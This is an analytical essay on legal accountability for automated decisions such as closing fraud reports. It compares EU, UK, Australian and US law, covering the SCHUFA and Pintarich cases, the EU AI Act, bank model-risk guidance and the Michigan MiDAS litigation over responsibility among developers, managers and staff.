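The SCHUFA case began when a lender refused a loan to a woman known in the proceedings as OQ, after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA, a German credit agency. OQ asked the agency what data it held on her. SCHUFA disclosed her score and described its method in broad terms, but withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets. It added that its customers, not SCHUFA, made the decisions. A data protection regulator sided with the agency, and OQ went to court.

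If the agency had been right, she would have had no way to get an explanation. Only the lender would have made a decision, so only the lender would have owed her the "meaningful information about the logic involved" that the GDPR requires for automated decisions, and lenders generally do not have that information. The agency had it, but would have owed her no explanation because it had decided nothing. The CJEU called this a gap in legal protection and closed it by reading "decision" broadly. The court held that calculating a score is itself a decision if the score plays a "determining role" in what the recipient then does. The German court had found that banks refused the loan in almost all cases where the score was too low.

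The judgment therefore attributes the decision to the party that has the reasons an unsuccessful applicant needs. It does less to identify a responsible individual, because the duty falls on the "controller", the body that determines why and how personal data are used, which is usually an organisation. Article 22 does not make the fraud unit's investigators answerable for closures, so any formal responsibility they have must come from another law or the unit's own rules.

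The score that closes a fraud report more than meets the SCHUFA test, because nothing else plays any role. But the model developer would probably not be answerable to the man under that judgment. SCHUFA calculated scores on its own account and supplied them to lenders. Here, the unit runs the developer's software on its own cases, so the unit is likely to be the controller throughout. It would owe the man the explanation, but if its contract lets the developer keep the weights secret, it would be no better able to give one than OQ's lender was.

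The court dealt with secrecy in a later case, CK v Dun & Bradstreet, decided on 27 February 2025. According to A&O Shearman's *CJEU issues judgment on balancing the right of access*, the case was mainly about the meaning of "meaningful information about the logic involved". A mobile phone company had refused CK a contract costing about €10 a month after an automated credit check. The court held that CK was entitled to an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied, and that providing a complicated formula would not be enough. A company that claims trade secrecy must show the disputed information to a regulator or court, which then weighs the competing interests. The court also suggested that it might be enough to explain how far different data would have changed the result.

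With an explanation of that kind, the man would have known that the box for bank details was empty, and he could have sent the number again. He still would not have known why reports with an empty box are closed without anyone reading the description. Only the managers can explain that, and a right to information about the logic of one decision may not cover their reasons for the policy.

The scope of the court's definition is still unsettled. SCHUFA was an easy case because the banks had so little discretion in practice, and *When is a decision automated?* predicts that "determining role" will be harder to apply elsewhere. An Austrian dispute between a consumer group and an online retailer has since raised the question of how far Article 22 covers retailers' automated risk scoring. The case was on its way to the EU court when Westphal (2025) reported on it in *Scope of GDPR curbs on automated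 credit scoring*.

The article may also change under a package of amendments called the Digital Omnibus. The Council of the EU's *Omnibus VII (Digital Omnibus)* (2026), a note on a compromise text from April, keeps the prohibition but clarifies that an automated decision can be "necessary" for a contract even if a person could have made it instead. Member states agreed their negotiating position on 21 October (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026). According to Rijo's *EU Council agrees 4-month cookie re-ask wait for Digital Omnibus talks* (2026), the European Parliament had not adopted a position by 25 October. The clarification about contracts would help lenders, but not a fraud unit, which has no contract with the people who report to it.

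### Police work and the British changes

When police forces in the EU use personal data to investigate crime, they are covered by Directive 2016/680 rather than the GDPR. EU countries have to write the directive into their own law. Like the GDPR, its Article 11 prohibits decisions based solely on automated processing, unless EU or national law authorises them and gives the person at least a right to human intervention. Article 11 looks stricter because it lacks the GDPR's exceptions for contracts and consent, but *When is a decision automated?* notes that its standards of transparency are lower.

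Article 11 also refers to "adverse" legal effects, while Article 22 refers to legal effects of any kind. Binns and Veale infer from this difference that Article 22 covers favourable decisions too. The word "adverse" is important for closures because a closure is good for the suspect.

The United Kingdom kept the GDPR after leaving the EU but has since loosened it. The GDPR generally prohibited solely automated decisions with significant effects. Section 80 of the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 now generally allows them, with safeguards and tighter limits on decisions that use sensitive data such as health records.

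| | Effects that count | Starting point | What the person gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| **EU, general (Article 22)** | Legal or similarly significant | Prohibited, unless a contract, the law or explicit consent allows it | Human intervention, a say and a chance to contest, or safeguards set by the authorising law |
| **EU, police (Article 11)** | Adverse legal effects, or significant effects | Prohibited, unless the law allows it | At least human intervention |
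| **UK, general (Articles 22A to 22D)** | Legal or similarly significant | Allowed, with limits on sensitive data | Information, a say, human intervention and a chance to contest |
| **UK, police (sections 50A to 50D)** | Adverse only | Allowed, with limits on sensitive data | The same, unless an exemption applies |

A decision is solely automated under the new British rules if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone judging this must consider how far the decision relies on profiling, meaning the automated evaluation of a person's characteristics or behaviour. Ministers can also, with Parliament's approval, make regulations that determine whether particular arrangements count as meaningful involvement. They could presumably use this power to decide whether a manager who samples closed reports is meaningfully involved in all the closures.

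Using the police exemption can leave a force with more decisions to review than the ordinary safeguards would. A force can withhold the safeguards if, for example, they would prejudice the detection of crime. A fraud unit might well argue that telling people why reports score low would teach fraudsters how to avoid attention. But a force that relies on the exemption must reconsider the decision as soon as reasonably practicable, with meaningful human involvement. If the unit claimed the exemption for every closure, its staff would have to look at all 7,000 reports, which would defeat the purpose of the software. Under the ordinary safeguards, they would have to look only at reports whose senders asked them to.

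The Act uses a weaker test for the intelligence services. It treats a decision as entirely automated only if the process lacks "an opportunity for a human being to accept, reject or influence the decision". If that test applied to the fraud unit, every closure might fall outside the rules because a manager had the power to reopen any report, even if the manager never used it.

The ordinary duties of data protection law apply whether or not a decision meets any of these thresholds. The ICO's *What if Article 22 doesn't apply to our processing?*, guidance from the UK regulator, makes this point about decisions that involve a person, and the same general principles apply in the EU. For example, the Dutch data protection authority found that the software used to look for fraud in childcare benefit claims processed data in a discriminatory, and therefore unfair, way because it took account of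 dual nationality. Under the GDPR a controller must also be able to demonstrate that it complies with the principles, including accuracy, which would be difficult for a unit that has never examined a closed report.

### Whether a closure is a decision about the victim

The man has a reasonable claim to be protected by these rules, but several parts of it could be challenged. He is certainly a data subject, because the report contains his name and payments, and Directive 2016/680 lists victims among the people whose data the police hold. The closure also looks like a decision, since it ends the handling of his report and produces a letter.

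Barros Vale and Zanfir-Fortuna point out that Article 22 can apply without any profiling and does not require the automated processing to be meant to evaluate aspects of a person. The EU's previous law of 1995 did require this, so the unit would have had a stronger objection under that law if it argued that the model assessed the report and not the man.

The effect on him is harder to establish. He generally has no legal right to an investigation, so the closure may have no legal effect. The unit could also argue that the closure left him no worse off than he was after the fraud. But the court found that the score affected OQ significantly, even though the refusal left her no worse off than before she applied for her loan. The regulation also lists automatic refusal of credit as an example of a significant effect. Refusing to look for a stolen deposit should therefore be capable of being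 one too, particularly when the loss is large and the police are the only realistic way to recover it.

EU law on victims also supports him. Under Directive 2012/29, victims can ask to be told of a decision not to proceed with an investigation and to be given at least brief reasons for it. Legislators therefore saw ending an investigation as a decision that matters to the victim, which makes it awkward for a force to maintain that nothing was decided. This does not prove that the decision crosses the threshold in Article 11, and a standard sentence about insufficient evidence might satisfy the duty to give reasons.

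The closure probably counts as a decision about him under wording like Article 22's. This is less certain under the British police rules, because he would have to show that being left without help is an adverse effect. SCHUFA and Dun & Bradstreet offer only indirect support, since both concerned people whose creditworthiness an algorithm had assessed, not people who had asked the authorities for help.

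*Digital welfare fraud detection and the Dutch SyRI judgment* (2025) describes a case about SyRI, a system that combined government data to select people for fraud investigations. The Dutch court accepted that submitting a risk report on somebody significantly affected that person, even though it had no legal effect. The court did not decide whether Article 22 applied, because it could assess the SyRI legislation under the right to private life in the European Convention on Human Rights. By the same reasoning, passing the man's report to an investigator might significantly affect the false landlord. The suspect would therefore have a clearer claim to protection when the case goes forward than the victim has when it does not.

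The mismatch is worse with a bank's money-laundering alerts. The data in an alert are mostly about the bank's customer. If the software closes the alert, the customer benefits, usually without knowing that the alert existed. If Article 22 covers favourable decisions, and if closing an alert is significant enough to count, the customer would have the right to contest the closure, even if they were laundering money. The people whose stolen money passed through the account may not appear in the alert at all. If the system never generated an alert, it is even harder to say that it made a decision about anybody.

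The rules work much better for benefit claims. If software refuses a claim that no one has read, the decision is about the claimant, affects their legal entitlement, and goes against them. But no right attached to the man's data can help later victims of the false landlord, because they are not in his report, even though wrongly closing it may harm them more than it harmed him.

### Australian deeming provisions

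Australian statutes often use a legal fiction to settle whose decision an automated decision is. Under section 6A of the Social Security (Administration) Act 1999, the Secretary, who heads the responsible government department, may arrange for computer programs under the Secretary's control to make decisions that the Secretary could make. The law then treats the program's decision as the Secretary's. The Migration Act 1958 contains a similar provision for the immigration minister, and a companion section lets the minister substitute a more favourable decision if the program was not working properly.

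Such provisions let a claimant whose benefit a computer has cancelled appeal as if the Secretary had cancelled it, and the department cannot argue that nobody made a decision. On appeal, a tribunal can reconsider the facts and make a new decision, so a person eventually examines the case. The claimant may also be entitled to written reasons.

The Secretary did not think about the claim and probably does not know that it exists, so somebody in the department has to work out afterwards what the program did and write it up as the Secretary's reasoning. This can be adequate for a program that applies fixed rules, because the rules are the reasons and an official can check whether the program applied them correctly. For a predictive score, the official could describe the factors and weights but would have to supply a justification that nobody had in mind at the time. Deeming the decision to be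 the Secretary's therefore guarantees that somebody can be named as the decision-maker, but somebody can explain the decision only if the department has kept good records and the program is simple enough to follow.

### Pintarich and the need for a mental process

Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation (2018), which did not depend on a deeming provision, shows more clearly why deeming matters. The taxpayer owed a large sum in tax and interest and had asked the tax office to waive the interest. In December 2014 he received a letter saying that he could settle the debt by paying about A$839,000 by the end of January, a figure it described as including the interest. He borrowed money and paid. The tax office later told him that it had sent the letter by mistake and that he still owed a substantial amount of interest.

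An officer had entered some information into a computer system, which produced the letter from a template. Nobody checked the text before it went out. The Full Court of the Federal Court held, by two to one, that the letter did not contain a decision to waive the interest. Such a decision would have bound the tax office. The majority reasoned that a decision generally requires both a mental process of reaching a conclusion and some outward expression of it, and that nobody had reached the conclusion the letter expressed.

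Justice Kerr dissented. He thought the legal idea of a decision had to adapt to how agencies now make decisions, since automated systems were increasingly producing outcomes without any human mental process. He also thought it unfair for an agency to send a person a formal letter and then disown it because of what its officer had been thinking, which the recipient could not have known.

The dissent seems the better guide for reports closed by machine. If the majority's test applied to the fraud unit without any deeming provision, the unit could tell the man that it had not decided to close his report, because nobody had thought about it. A court might then have no decision to review, and an organisation would be safer from challenge the less it examined its cases. However, in the case before the majority, an officer had considered a payment arrangement and the computer had produced a letter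 about a different matter. The system was not designed to decide alone. A later court could reasonably confine the ruling to such mistakes and hold that managers who deliberately set up an automated process had done all the thinking a decision requires.

Deeming provisions avoid the problem, but Parliament has added them statute by statute, so a claimant's position can depend on which agency sent the letter. In 2023 a royal commission into Robodebt, an unlawful scheme for recovering welfare debts, recommended that the government consider a consistent legal framework for automation in public services, including a clear route to review. The Attorney-General's Department began consulting on such a framework in November 2024. A separate 2024 amendment to the Privacy Act requires organisations, from 10 December 2026, to describe in their privacy policies the kinds of significant decisions they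 make using computer programs and personal information. These descriptions are general, so the man could not learn from them that such a decision had been made about him.

Even a general deeming law might not help him much. Under the main federal statute on judicial review, as the High Court interpreted it in Griffith University v Tang (2005), a reviewable decision must itself affect legal rights or obligations. A benefit refusal easily meets this test, but closing a fraud report may not, even if the law named the head of the unit as the decision-maker.

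### The American exemption

US tax law's approach is nearly the opposite of Europe's. In 1998 Congress was concerned that tax examiners were threatening people with penalties to make them settle, so section 6751(b) of the Internal Revenue Code requires an examiner's immediate supervisor to approve most penalties personally and in writing. It exempts certain routine penalties and any other penalty "automatically calculated through electronic means".

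Walquist v Commissioner (2019) tested that exception. A married couple had claimed a large deduction on grounds that the courts regard as frivolous. Software at the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) identified the problem, calculated the extra tax, and added a 20% penalty for substantially understating what they owed. The couple did not respond to the IRS's letters in a way that brought in an examiner, so the system issued the formal notice without human review. The US Tax Court held that no supervisor had to approve the penalty. It is hard to see who could have approved it, since a program has no supervisor and the section refers to the immediate supervisor of the individual who made the determination.

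The exemption is sensible if approval is meant to stop examiners from using penalties as threats, because nobody is bargaining with the taxpayer when software imposes the penalty. The penalty in Walquist was also mostly arithmetic. Another part of section 6751 requires every penalty notice to identify the penalty and show how the IRS calculated it, so the couple could check the result without knowing who was responsible for it.

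Some penalties, though, require judgment as well as arithmetic. The National Taxpayer Advocate, an official within the IRS who represents taxpayers' interests, has asked Congress to require an employee to determine every negligence penalty and a supervisor to approve it. Negligence depends on how much care someone took, which a mismatch between two figures cannot establish. A fraud report's score has the same limitation. Even if the unit showed the man exactly how the weights added up, he would still not know whether dropping his report was reasonable.

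Regulations that the Treasury issued in December 2024 define the exception more precisely. A penalty falls within it if an IRS computer program automatically generates the notice proposing the penalty. If the taxpayer then challenges the penalty or the underlying tax, and an employee considers the response before the IRS imposes the penalty, the exception no longer applies and a supervisor has to approve. If the taxpayer doesn't respond, perhaps because the letter went to an old address, the IRS can impose the penalty without review by an employee or a supervisor.

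Europe's Article 22 gives an organisation a reason to add a person to the process, even a token one, because human involvement lifts the restriction. Section 6751(b) instead gives the IRS a reason to keep its staff away from a case, because a supervisor must approve the penalty once an examiner is involved. The American rule also depends on the affected person objecting, and a taxpayer who gets a bill is much more likely to object than a victim who gets a standard letter.

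In any case, section 6751(b) covers only penalties that the IRS imposes, so it does not require anyone to approve a decision to leave a taxpayer alone, whether an examiner or a program makes it. American law is similarly reluctant to treat a failure to act against one person as a decision about another. In Linda R.S. v Richard D. (1973), the Supreme Court said that a private citizen has no interest that a court can recognise in whether the authorities prosecute someone else. On that view, the man could not have challenged the closure of his report in a federal court even if an investigator had read it in full.

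## How responsibility is divided between developers, managers and staff

A statute can treat the head of an agency as having made every automated decision, but other people chose what the software predicts and how many investigators the budget pays for. They sometimes made those choices years apart, and some of them work for outside companies.

### The choices behind a closure

Seven choices largely determine which cases staff never see. The table shows who would usually make each one in an organisation like the hypothetical fraud unit, where an outside company built the model.

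| Choice | Who usually makes it | Who can see its effects | Who is formally responsible |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Outcome predicted** | The developer, limited by what the unit's records contain | The developer, and anyone who reads the documentation | The unit, which accepted the model |
| **Training data** | The developer, using files that investigators once filled in | The developer, and outside checkers if it lets them look | The unit for its files, the developer under its contract |
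| **Threshold** | Managers, often on the developer's advice | Managers see the workload at once, but lost cases only through random review | The head of the unit |
| **Exempt case types** | Managers or ministers | Staff who receive the exempt cases | The head, or the minister who ordered the exemption |
| **Staffing** | Whoever sets the budget, often outside the unit | Investigators notice their caseload, but not the cases that extra colleagues would have read | The funding body, and the head for how the unit uses its staff |
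| **Monitoring** | Managers | Managers and auditors, if anyone keeps the results | The head |
| **Power to reopen** | Managers write the rules, and the developer builds the search function | Investigators who find a link and cannot follow it up | The head, although procedures may name the investigators |

Investigators make none of these choices. They supplied some of the old files, and they notice when caseloads change. If the unit's rules make them responsible for all 10,000 reports, responsibility falls on the group with the least influence over closures.

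The person formally responsible may not recognise a technical setting as a policy. *Algorithmic Harms in Child Welfare* (Saxena and Guha, 2023) cites research on a screening tool used in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, which found that the developers' design decisions effectively set policy outside democratic oversight. For example, the developers combined risk scores across a household, which made some families "risky by association". An official could easily approve such a tool without realising that it contained a rule about households.

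Saxena and Guha also spent two years observing a child welfare agency, where caseworkers did extra "repair work" to fix the disruption that algorithms caused. They had to fit it in around their other duties, so it was a poor substitute for better software. It did correct some mistakes, but caseworkers could do it because they dealt with the families directly, and nobody can do it for a report that the software has already closed.

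### Which choice lost the man's report

The fraud unit's 20 investigators each take 150 reports a month, so its managers set the threshold at whatever score lets about 3,000 through. Suppose the report about the false landlord had the 3,400th highest score that month.

The developer had trained the model to predict convictions because the unit's records contained them. If it had predicted whether a routine enquiry would identify a suspect, reports with an account number would probably have ranked higher. The training files also contained few solved rental frauds. The model missed the man's account number because he had typed it in the description instead of the box for bank details. If the software had read the description, his report might have ranked 900th.

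The managers could have kept the report from being closed automatically without changing the model. With 23 investigators instead of 20, the unit could have read 3,450 reports. It could also have asked each of the existing 20 to take 170. A rule exempting rental fraud from automatic closure would have worked too, but without more staff, fewer reports from other victims would have been read.

A random review of 2% of closures would have had a one in 50 chance of selecting this report, but reviews in earlier months might have revealed the problem with the description box. When investigators elsewhere came across the landlord's account, somebody could have searched the closed reports and reopened the man's case, although the landlord might have taken more deposits by then.

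Several of these changes would each have saved the report on their own. The developer can therefore truthfully say that three more investigators would have saved it, and the managers can say the same of better software, but this excuses neither of them.

Better software would have moved the man's report up the queue and pushed another below the threshold. If the new ranking was more accurate, the unit would have lost fewer solvable reports, but it would still have closed 7,000 a month. Only the people who control staffing and workloads could have reduced that number.

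### Many hands and long supply chains

It is hard to tell who should answer for the man's report because of the problem of many hands, which goes back to a 1980 article by the political theorist Dennis Thompson, *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials*. Thompson was dissatisfied with two common answers, because holding the person at the top responsible ignores how little that person may have known or controlled, and holding the whole organisation responsible can let every individual in it avoid blame.

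Thompson preferred to judge officials one by one, asking whether their acts or omissions helped cause the outcome, and whether they acted in ignorance or under compulsion. This resembles the fourth approach Bovens later described, in which individuals answer for their actual contributions. It suits the fraud unit well, if somebody kept a record of who decided what. Under this approach, a manager who knew about the empty box also has to answer for leaving it, even though a programmer created the problem.

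Thompson was writing mainly about officials within a government. Jennifer Cobbe, Michael Veale and Jatinder Singh point out in *Understanding accountability in algorithmic supply chains* (2023) that several companies, linked by flows of data, may now produce a system together. The fraud unit's developer might rent computers from one company and buy a service from another to pick out names and account numbers from text. Each company knows its own suppliers and customers but may know little about the rest of the chain. Cobbe and colleagues call the limit of what an actor can see its "accountability horizon".

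If the text service changed one night and stopped recognising account numbers typed with spaces, some reports would get lower scores the next day, even though the developer had not changed the model and the managers had not moved the threshold. An inquiry could question the head of the unit and probably the developer, but the engineers who made the change would work for a company that had no contract with the unit. The unit could partly protect itself by requiring the developer to name its suppliers and announce changes in advance, though a small police force buying a standard product may have little power to insist on this.

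### What American bank supervisors expect

US bank supervisors have long advised banks on how to divide the work of building and checking models. On 17 April 2026, *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (SR 26-2) replaced the 2011 guidance (SR 11-7). The Federal Reserve issued the new guidance jointly with the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC).

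SR 26-2 recommends that developers, whose judgement shapes a model's design, inputs and assumptions, start with a clear statement of its purpose. Users contribute practical knowledge, and business managers may question the methods when results are unexpected. Validators assess the model's reliability and limits, generally before its first use. Internal auditors then evaluate whether this checking is rigorous, without repeating it. The guidance also calls for "effective challenge", which means criticism from objective experts with enough independence and standing to get the model changed.

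The 2011 guidance divided the roles into ownership, controls and compliance, and generally made business units responsible for the risks of the models they used. SR 26-2 advises banks to specify which individuals are responsible for key activities, but it names no "owner" and lets the banks choose those individuals. Senior-manager regimes, by contrast, attach duties to particular executives.

A bank that buys its model still has to understand and monitor it. SR 26-2 says that the same principles apply even though a vendor may withhold its code, data or methods. Sound practice includes validating the vendor's product and comparing its results with real outcomes. If the vendor customises it, the bank should document and justify the adjustments. In the fraud unit, the managers would therefore be responsible for finding out that the model ignored the description box, even if the developer refused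 to show them the code.

Some of this advice is hard to follow when software closes alerts. Analysts who never receive the closed alerts will not notice anything unexpected about them. Validators cannot compare a closure with its real outcome unless somebody has investigated the alert. Reviewing a random sample of closed alerts would fill both gaps, but SR 26-2 does not specifically recommend it.

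The guidance also defines model risk as the potential for "adverse financial consequences". These would include a fine for missing money laundering, but the definition does not mention harm to people outside the bank. However, the supervisors generally regard models that help a bank meet regulatory requirements as riskier than others, so models that detect money laundering should receive closer scrutiny.

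The supervisors have nevertheless withdrawn their separate advice on models used to detect money laundering. OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), a bulletin published with the guidance, rescinds a 2021 statement on these systems, and SR 26-2 has no section to replace it. The new definition of a model excludes fixed rules with no statistical, economic or financial theory behind them. Stout, a consultancy, concludes that basic alert thresholds may therefore no longer count as models. A statistical triage model that closes alerts would still count.

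SR 26-2 would not cover an AI agent that investigates and closes alerts by itself, because it excludes generative and agentic AI as "novel and rapidly evolving". Banks are supposed to rely on their general risk management to decide what controls such tools need. The exclusion is understandable, but it gives banks the least specific guidance on the software that could take over the most work from analysts. When the regulators published the guidance, they planned to ask the public for information about banks' use of AI, including agents.

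Stout also reads SR 26-2 as explicitly allowing validators to work closer to the developers. SR 26-2 itself is less definite. It says good validation depends on rigour rather than on how a bank organises its risk management, but it still calls for challengers to be independent enough to stay objective.

None of the guidance is binding. The supervisors expect it to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets, and they promise not to criticise a bank merely for departing from it. They can still act if poor management of models leads to unsafe practices or breaches of the law. Each bank therefore mostly decides for itself how to divide roles, and an outsider would need its internal documents to find out who was responsible for a closed alert.

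### Providers and deployers under the EU's AI Act

The EU's AI Act divides duties between the "provider", which develops an AI system or has one developed and puts it on the market under its own name, and the "deployer", which uses it. Article 14 obliges providers of high-risk systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, watch for faults, override its output and stop it. The provider can build some oversight measures into the system and leave others for the deployer to carry out.

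Under Article 26, deployers must follow the provider's instructions and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. They must also monitor the system, tell the provider about risks, and keep any automatic logs they control for at least six months. If they control the input data, they must make sure it is relevant and sufficiently representative.

If these rules covered the fraud unit, it could satisfy them by naming a manager who watches the overall figures and can switch the model off, but not by naming an investigator who has no access to closures and no power to stop the software. Article 14 does not generally require a person to see each case, so the unit could comply fully without anyone reading the man's report.

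The rules may not cover the fraud unit. The Act's list of high-risk uses, in Annex III, includes software that public authorities use to decide whether to grant or withdraw essential benefits. For police, it includes profiling people during investigations and evaluating the reliability of evidence. It does not expressly include predicting whether a case can be solved, or a bank's monitoring for money laundering. A benefit agency that refuses claims automatically is therefore much more likely to have these duties than a police force or bank that drops cases.

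Benefit agencies have more time to prepare than legislators originally intended. The high-risk requirements were originally due to start on 2 August 2026, according to Leaseurope, a trade body for the leasing industry. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to the law firm Cooley. Another law firm, Cuatrecasas, confirms in *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* that the part of the Act containing Articles 14 and 26 will now apply to the uses in Annex III from 2 December 2027. For high-risk AI embedded in products, the date is 2 August 2028.

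### Product liability

The AI Act regulates conduct but gives no right to compensation. The EU's new Product Liability Directive (2024/2853) does give one, for products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. It treats software as a product, so a manufacturer can be liable for a defect even if it was not careless. Courts can order the manufacturer to disclose evidence. They can also presume a defect if technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove and the claimant shows that a defect is likely.

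The directive would not help the man recover his deposit, because it covers death, personal injury, damage to private property and the loss of private data, but not purely financial loss. Most wrongly closed fraud reports and most wrongly refused benefit claims would therefore fall outside it.

A claim would be more plausible if software closed a report of an assault and the attacker then injured the victim again. The victim would still have to prove that the software was defective and that the defect caused the injury. If a police force had chosen a high threshold, the developer could argue that the product did what its customer asked. The directive is aimed at manufacturers and others in the supply chain, so a claim against the force over its threshold would usually have to rely on national law. In 2022 the European Commission proposed a separate AI liability directive that would have made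 some fault-based claims easier, including claims against users of AI, but it withdrew the proposal in 2025.

### MiDAS in Michigan

American courts had to decide how to divide responsibility among contractors, managers and staff after Michigan automated its search for unemployment benefit fraud. The Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS), which went live in October 2013, accused people of fraud, in many cases without any member of staff looking at the evidence.

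According to the dissenting opinion in *Cahoo v. SAS Institute, Inc*, a 2023 appeal ruling on FindLaw, an investigation typically began when a former employer objected to a claim, or when the MiDAS software found that somebody had received both wages and benefits in the same quarter. Employers reported wages by quarter, so the software spread them evenly over 13 weeks. If a woman claimed benefits in January and earned $1,300 from a new job in March, MiDAS treated her as having earned $100 in every week of the quarter, including the weeks of her claim.

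MiDAS then sent her a questionnaire that did not mention fraud. It asked why she believed she was entitled to benefits and offered eight answers. If she chose "I needed the money", or said that someone else had filed or certified her claim, the software found her guilty of fraud. It did the same if the agency received no reply within ten days. Only the answer "Other" took her case out of the automatic process. A finding of fraud meant she had to repay the benefits and pay a penalty of four times that amount, plus interest at 1% a month.

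MiDAS also searched up to six years back and often used old addresses. Michelle Davison, one of the people who later sued, learned of her debt when the agency intercepted her tax refund about 18 months after the finding. People who are accused may usually learn of a mistake sooner than victims whose reports were closed, but only if the letter reaches them.

### How often it was wrong

Michigan Public's *State review* (2016) reported the best-known figure, a 93% error rate, from a review of some of the cases. A federal judge later noted that the claimants' lawyers had taken the figure from news articles and had never obtained the audit report they cited for it. The agency's own later figures are more complete.

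*Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency, 2017) covers 62,784 fraud cases from October 2013 to August 2015 in which nobody had appealed. The computer alone had resolved 40,195 of them, and the agency reversed 85% of those findings. The other 22,589 had gone from the computer to an investigator, and the agency reversed 44% of those. Altogether, it reversed about 44,000 findings, or seven in ten.

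The error rate was half as high when an investigator was involved, but this may be because the software referred different sorts of case to staff. Sending cases to staff did not make the findings reliable. The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017) reports an interim review of the cases with staff involvement, which traced 72% of the reversals to the averaging of quarterly wages. An investigator who trusted those averages would have repeated the computer's mistake.

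The agency said that in most of the reversed cases, people had received money they were not entitled to but had not meant to defraud anyone. The software was therefore often right about the overpayment but wrong about the intent. The majority in the 2023 appeal ruled in favour of the agency's officials, but even it wrote that it made no sense to let a program make fraud findings that depend on a claimant's intent, to average wages, or to impose the heavy penalties.

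### How the courts treated each group

Several claimants, led by Patti Jo Cahoo, sued three contractors and 19 agency employees in 2017 under a federal law that allows people to claim damages from those who violate their constitutional rights while acting for a state. That law does not make supervisors liable for their subordinates' misconduct, so claimants have to show what each defendant did. This standard is close to Thompson's way of judging officials, and it proved hard to meet.

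When the court ruled in *Cahoo v. Fast Enterprises LLC* (FindLaw) in 2021, two contractors and five officials were still defendants. None of the officials had personally handled the claimants' fraud cases.

One contractor, CSG Government Solutions, managed the project and helped write the request for bids, which called for software that could decide every type of issue "without staff intervention". CSG also recommended averaging earnings where better evidence was missing. The other contractor, FAST Enterprises, built and configured the system. Both argued that the agency was the real cause of any harm. The judge replied that an outsider can still be liable if the agency's conduct was foreseeable, and that an agency could be expected to adopt the recommendations of an expert it had hired.

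FAST also argued that MiDAS was not a "person" that anyone could sue. An appeal court had already dismissed this argument in 2019, remarking that "MiDAS did not create itself". Finally, FAST said it had followed the state's directions in good faith. The judge rejected this, comparing it to a "just following orders" defence and noting that FAST had promised in its contract that its letter templates would comply with federal and state law.

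The contractors had some points in their favour. The judge accepted that FAST might have had little control over the agency's policies, and the agency had ignored CSG's recommendation for a clearer questionnaire that would have mentioned fraud. The judge ruled only that a jury should hear the claims, and no jury did. Muyskens (2024), in *Contractors Settle Unemployment Fraud Algorithm Lawsuit*, reported that the claimants dropped the case against the contractors that January.

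The judge dismissed the claims against three heads of units that dealt with debt collection, criminal fraud investigations and bankruptcies. One of them, Debra Singleton, ran a unit that collected the debts. She had no part in deciding who had committed fraud and no power to stop collection, and she testified that she did not know about the system's problems until 2017. Another, Doris Mitchell, managed staff who assembled files for the state's lawyers without reviewing whether the fraud findings were valid. Both acted on decisions they had not made, and the judge refused to hold them liable on the basis of their job titles.

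The case against the senior officials was largely about the forms. A team drafted each form and passed it to its head, who revised it and sent it to the legal department. It then went to Stephen Geskey, the lawyer in charge of policies and procedures, and finally to the agency's director. The approved questionnaire still didn't tell people that the agency suspected them of fraud. Geskey said that he had not personally checked whether certain forms were legally sufficient. When many people must approve a form, each can become more willing to assume that somebody else has checked it.

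Sharon Moffett-Massey had become director six months after MiDAS went live. The judge did not hold her responsible for the automatic findings, because she had inherited the feature and switched it off in August 2015 after staff reported problems. But her name appeared on the questionnaires and fraud findings under the words "authorized by", and the judge left a jury to decide whether she had approved or tolerated the defective forms and the rules that inferred fraud when people did not reply. Geskey had repeatedly advised against those rules, so the judge cleared him of responsibility for them but left his part in the forms to the jury.

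In 2023 the appeal court gave both officials qualified immunity, which protects public officials from damages unless they violated clearly established law. The four remaining claimants did not lose money until months or years after the findings, and they had a right to appeal in the meantime. The majority found no earlier case showing that this procedure was unlawful. The majority did not decide whether the forms were constitutional, or whether the two officials were responsible for them. The dissenting judge would have sent the case to a jury.

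In 2021 the judge thought that Clayton Tierney, who directed the modernisation project, appeared to have had more responsibility for it than any other employee. But Tierney had been out of the case since 2018, because the claimants' complaint had named him without describing anything he did. When outsiders must prove what each person did before they have seen an agency's records, they can easily miss the person who contributed most.

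Claimants had more success against the agency as a whole. In a separate class action, a court approved a $20 million settlement for about 3,000 people in January 2024 (Carr, 2024, *Case Over the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's Faulty Automated System Finally Settled*). The claimants did not have to identify which official had approved which form. But managers learn little from a payment by the state about what each of them should have done differently.

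### Whether developers should pay when nobody reviews the output

In 2019 the American Medical Association adopted a policy that developers of autonomous diagnostic systems are in the best position to manage liability for misdiagnosis, and must accept it. One such system is IDx-DR, which the US Food and Drug Administration authorised in April 2018. It examines photographs of the retina for signs of diabetic eye disease and gives a result without a specialist interpreting the images. Its developer had already agreed to accept liability before the policy was adopted, and carried malpractice insurance.

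The argument for developer liability is that a doctor who reviews a diagnosis can catch an error, and so can fairly share the blame for missing it, but if nobody reviews the diagnosis, only the developer can make it more accurate. The developer can also spread the cost of errors over all its customers. Liability would discourage developers from blaming their own software, as FAST tried to do. Lima and colleagues also worry that developers could use algorithms, or the people subject to them, as scapegoats, and they defend strict regulation to prevent this.

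Applied to the fraud unit, this would make the developer pay for false closures, since no investigator reviews those either. The managers would then have an incentive to raise the threshold, because they would save staff time while the developer paid for the additional mistakes. IDx-DR is different because its maker sets the point at which it refers a patient, and regulators approved the product with that setting. A clinic with busy eye specialists cannot make it refer fewer patients.

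The deploying organisation should answer for the threshold and the staffing if the developer has told it the likely effects of each setting. Kent Police could weigh caseload against lost cases when they chose EBIT's threshold because they had an estimate of both. A manager whose developer supplied misleading error rates could not make that comparison properly, so more of the responsibility for the resulting losses should fall on the developer.

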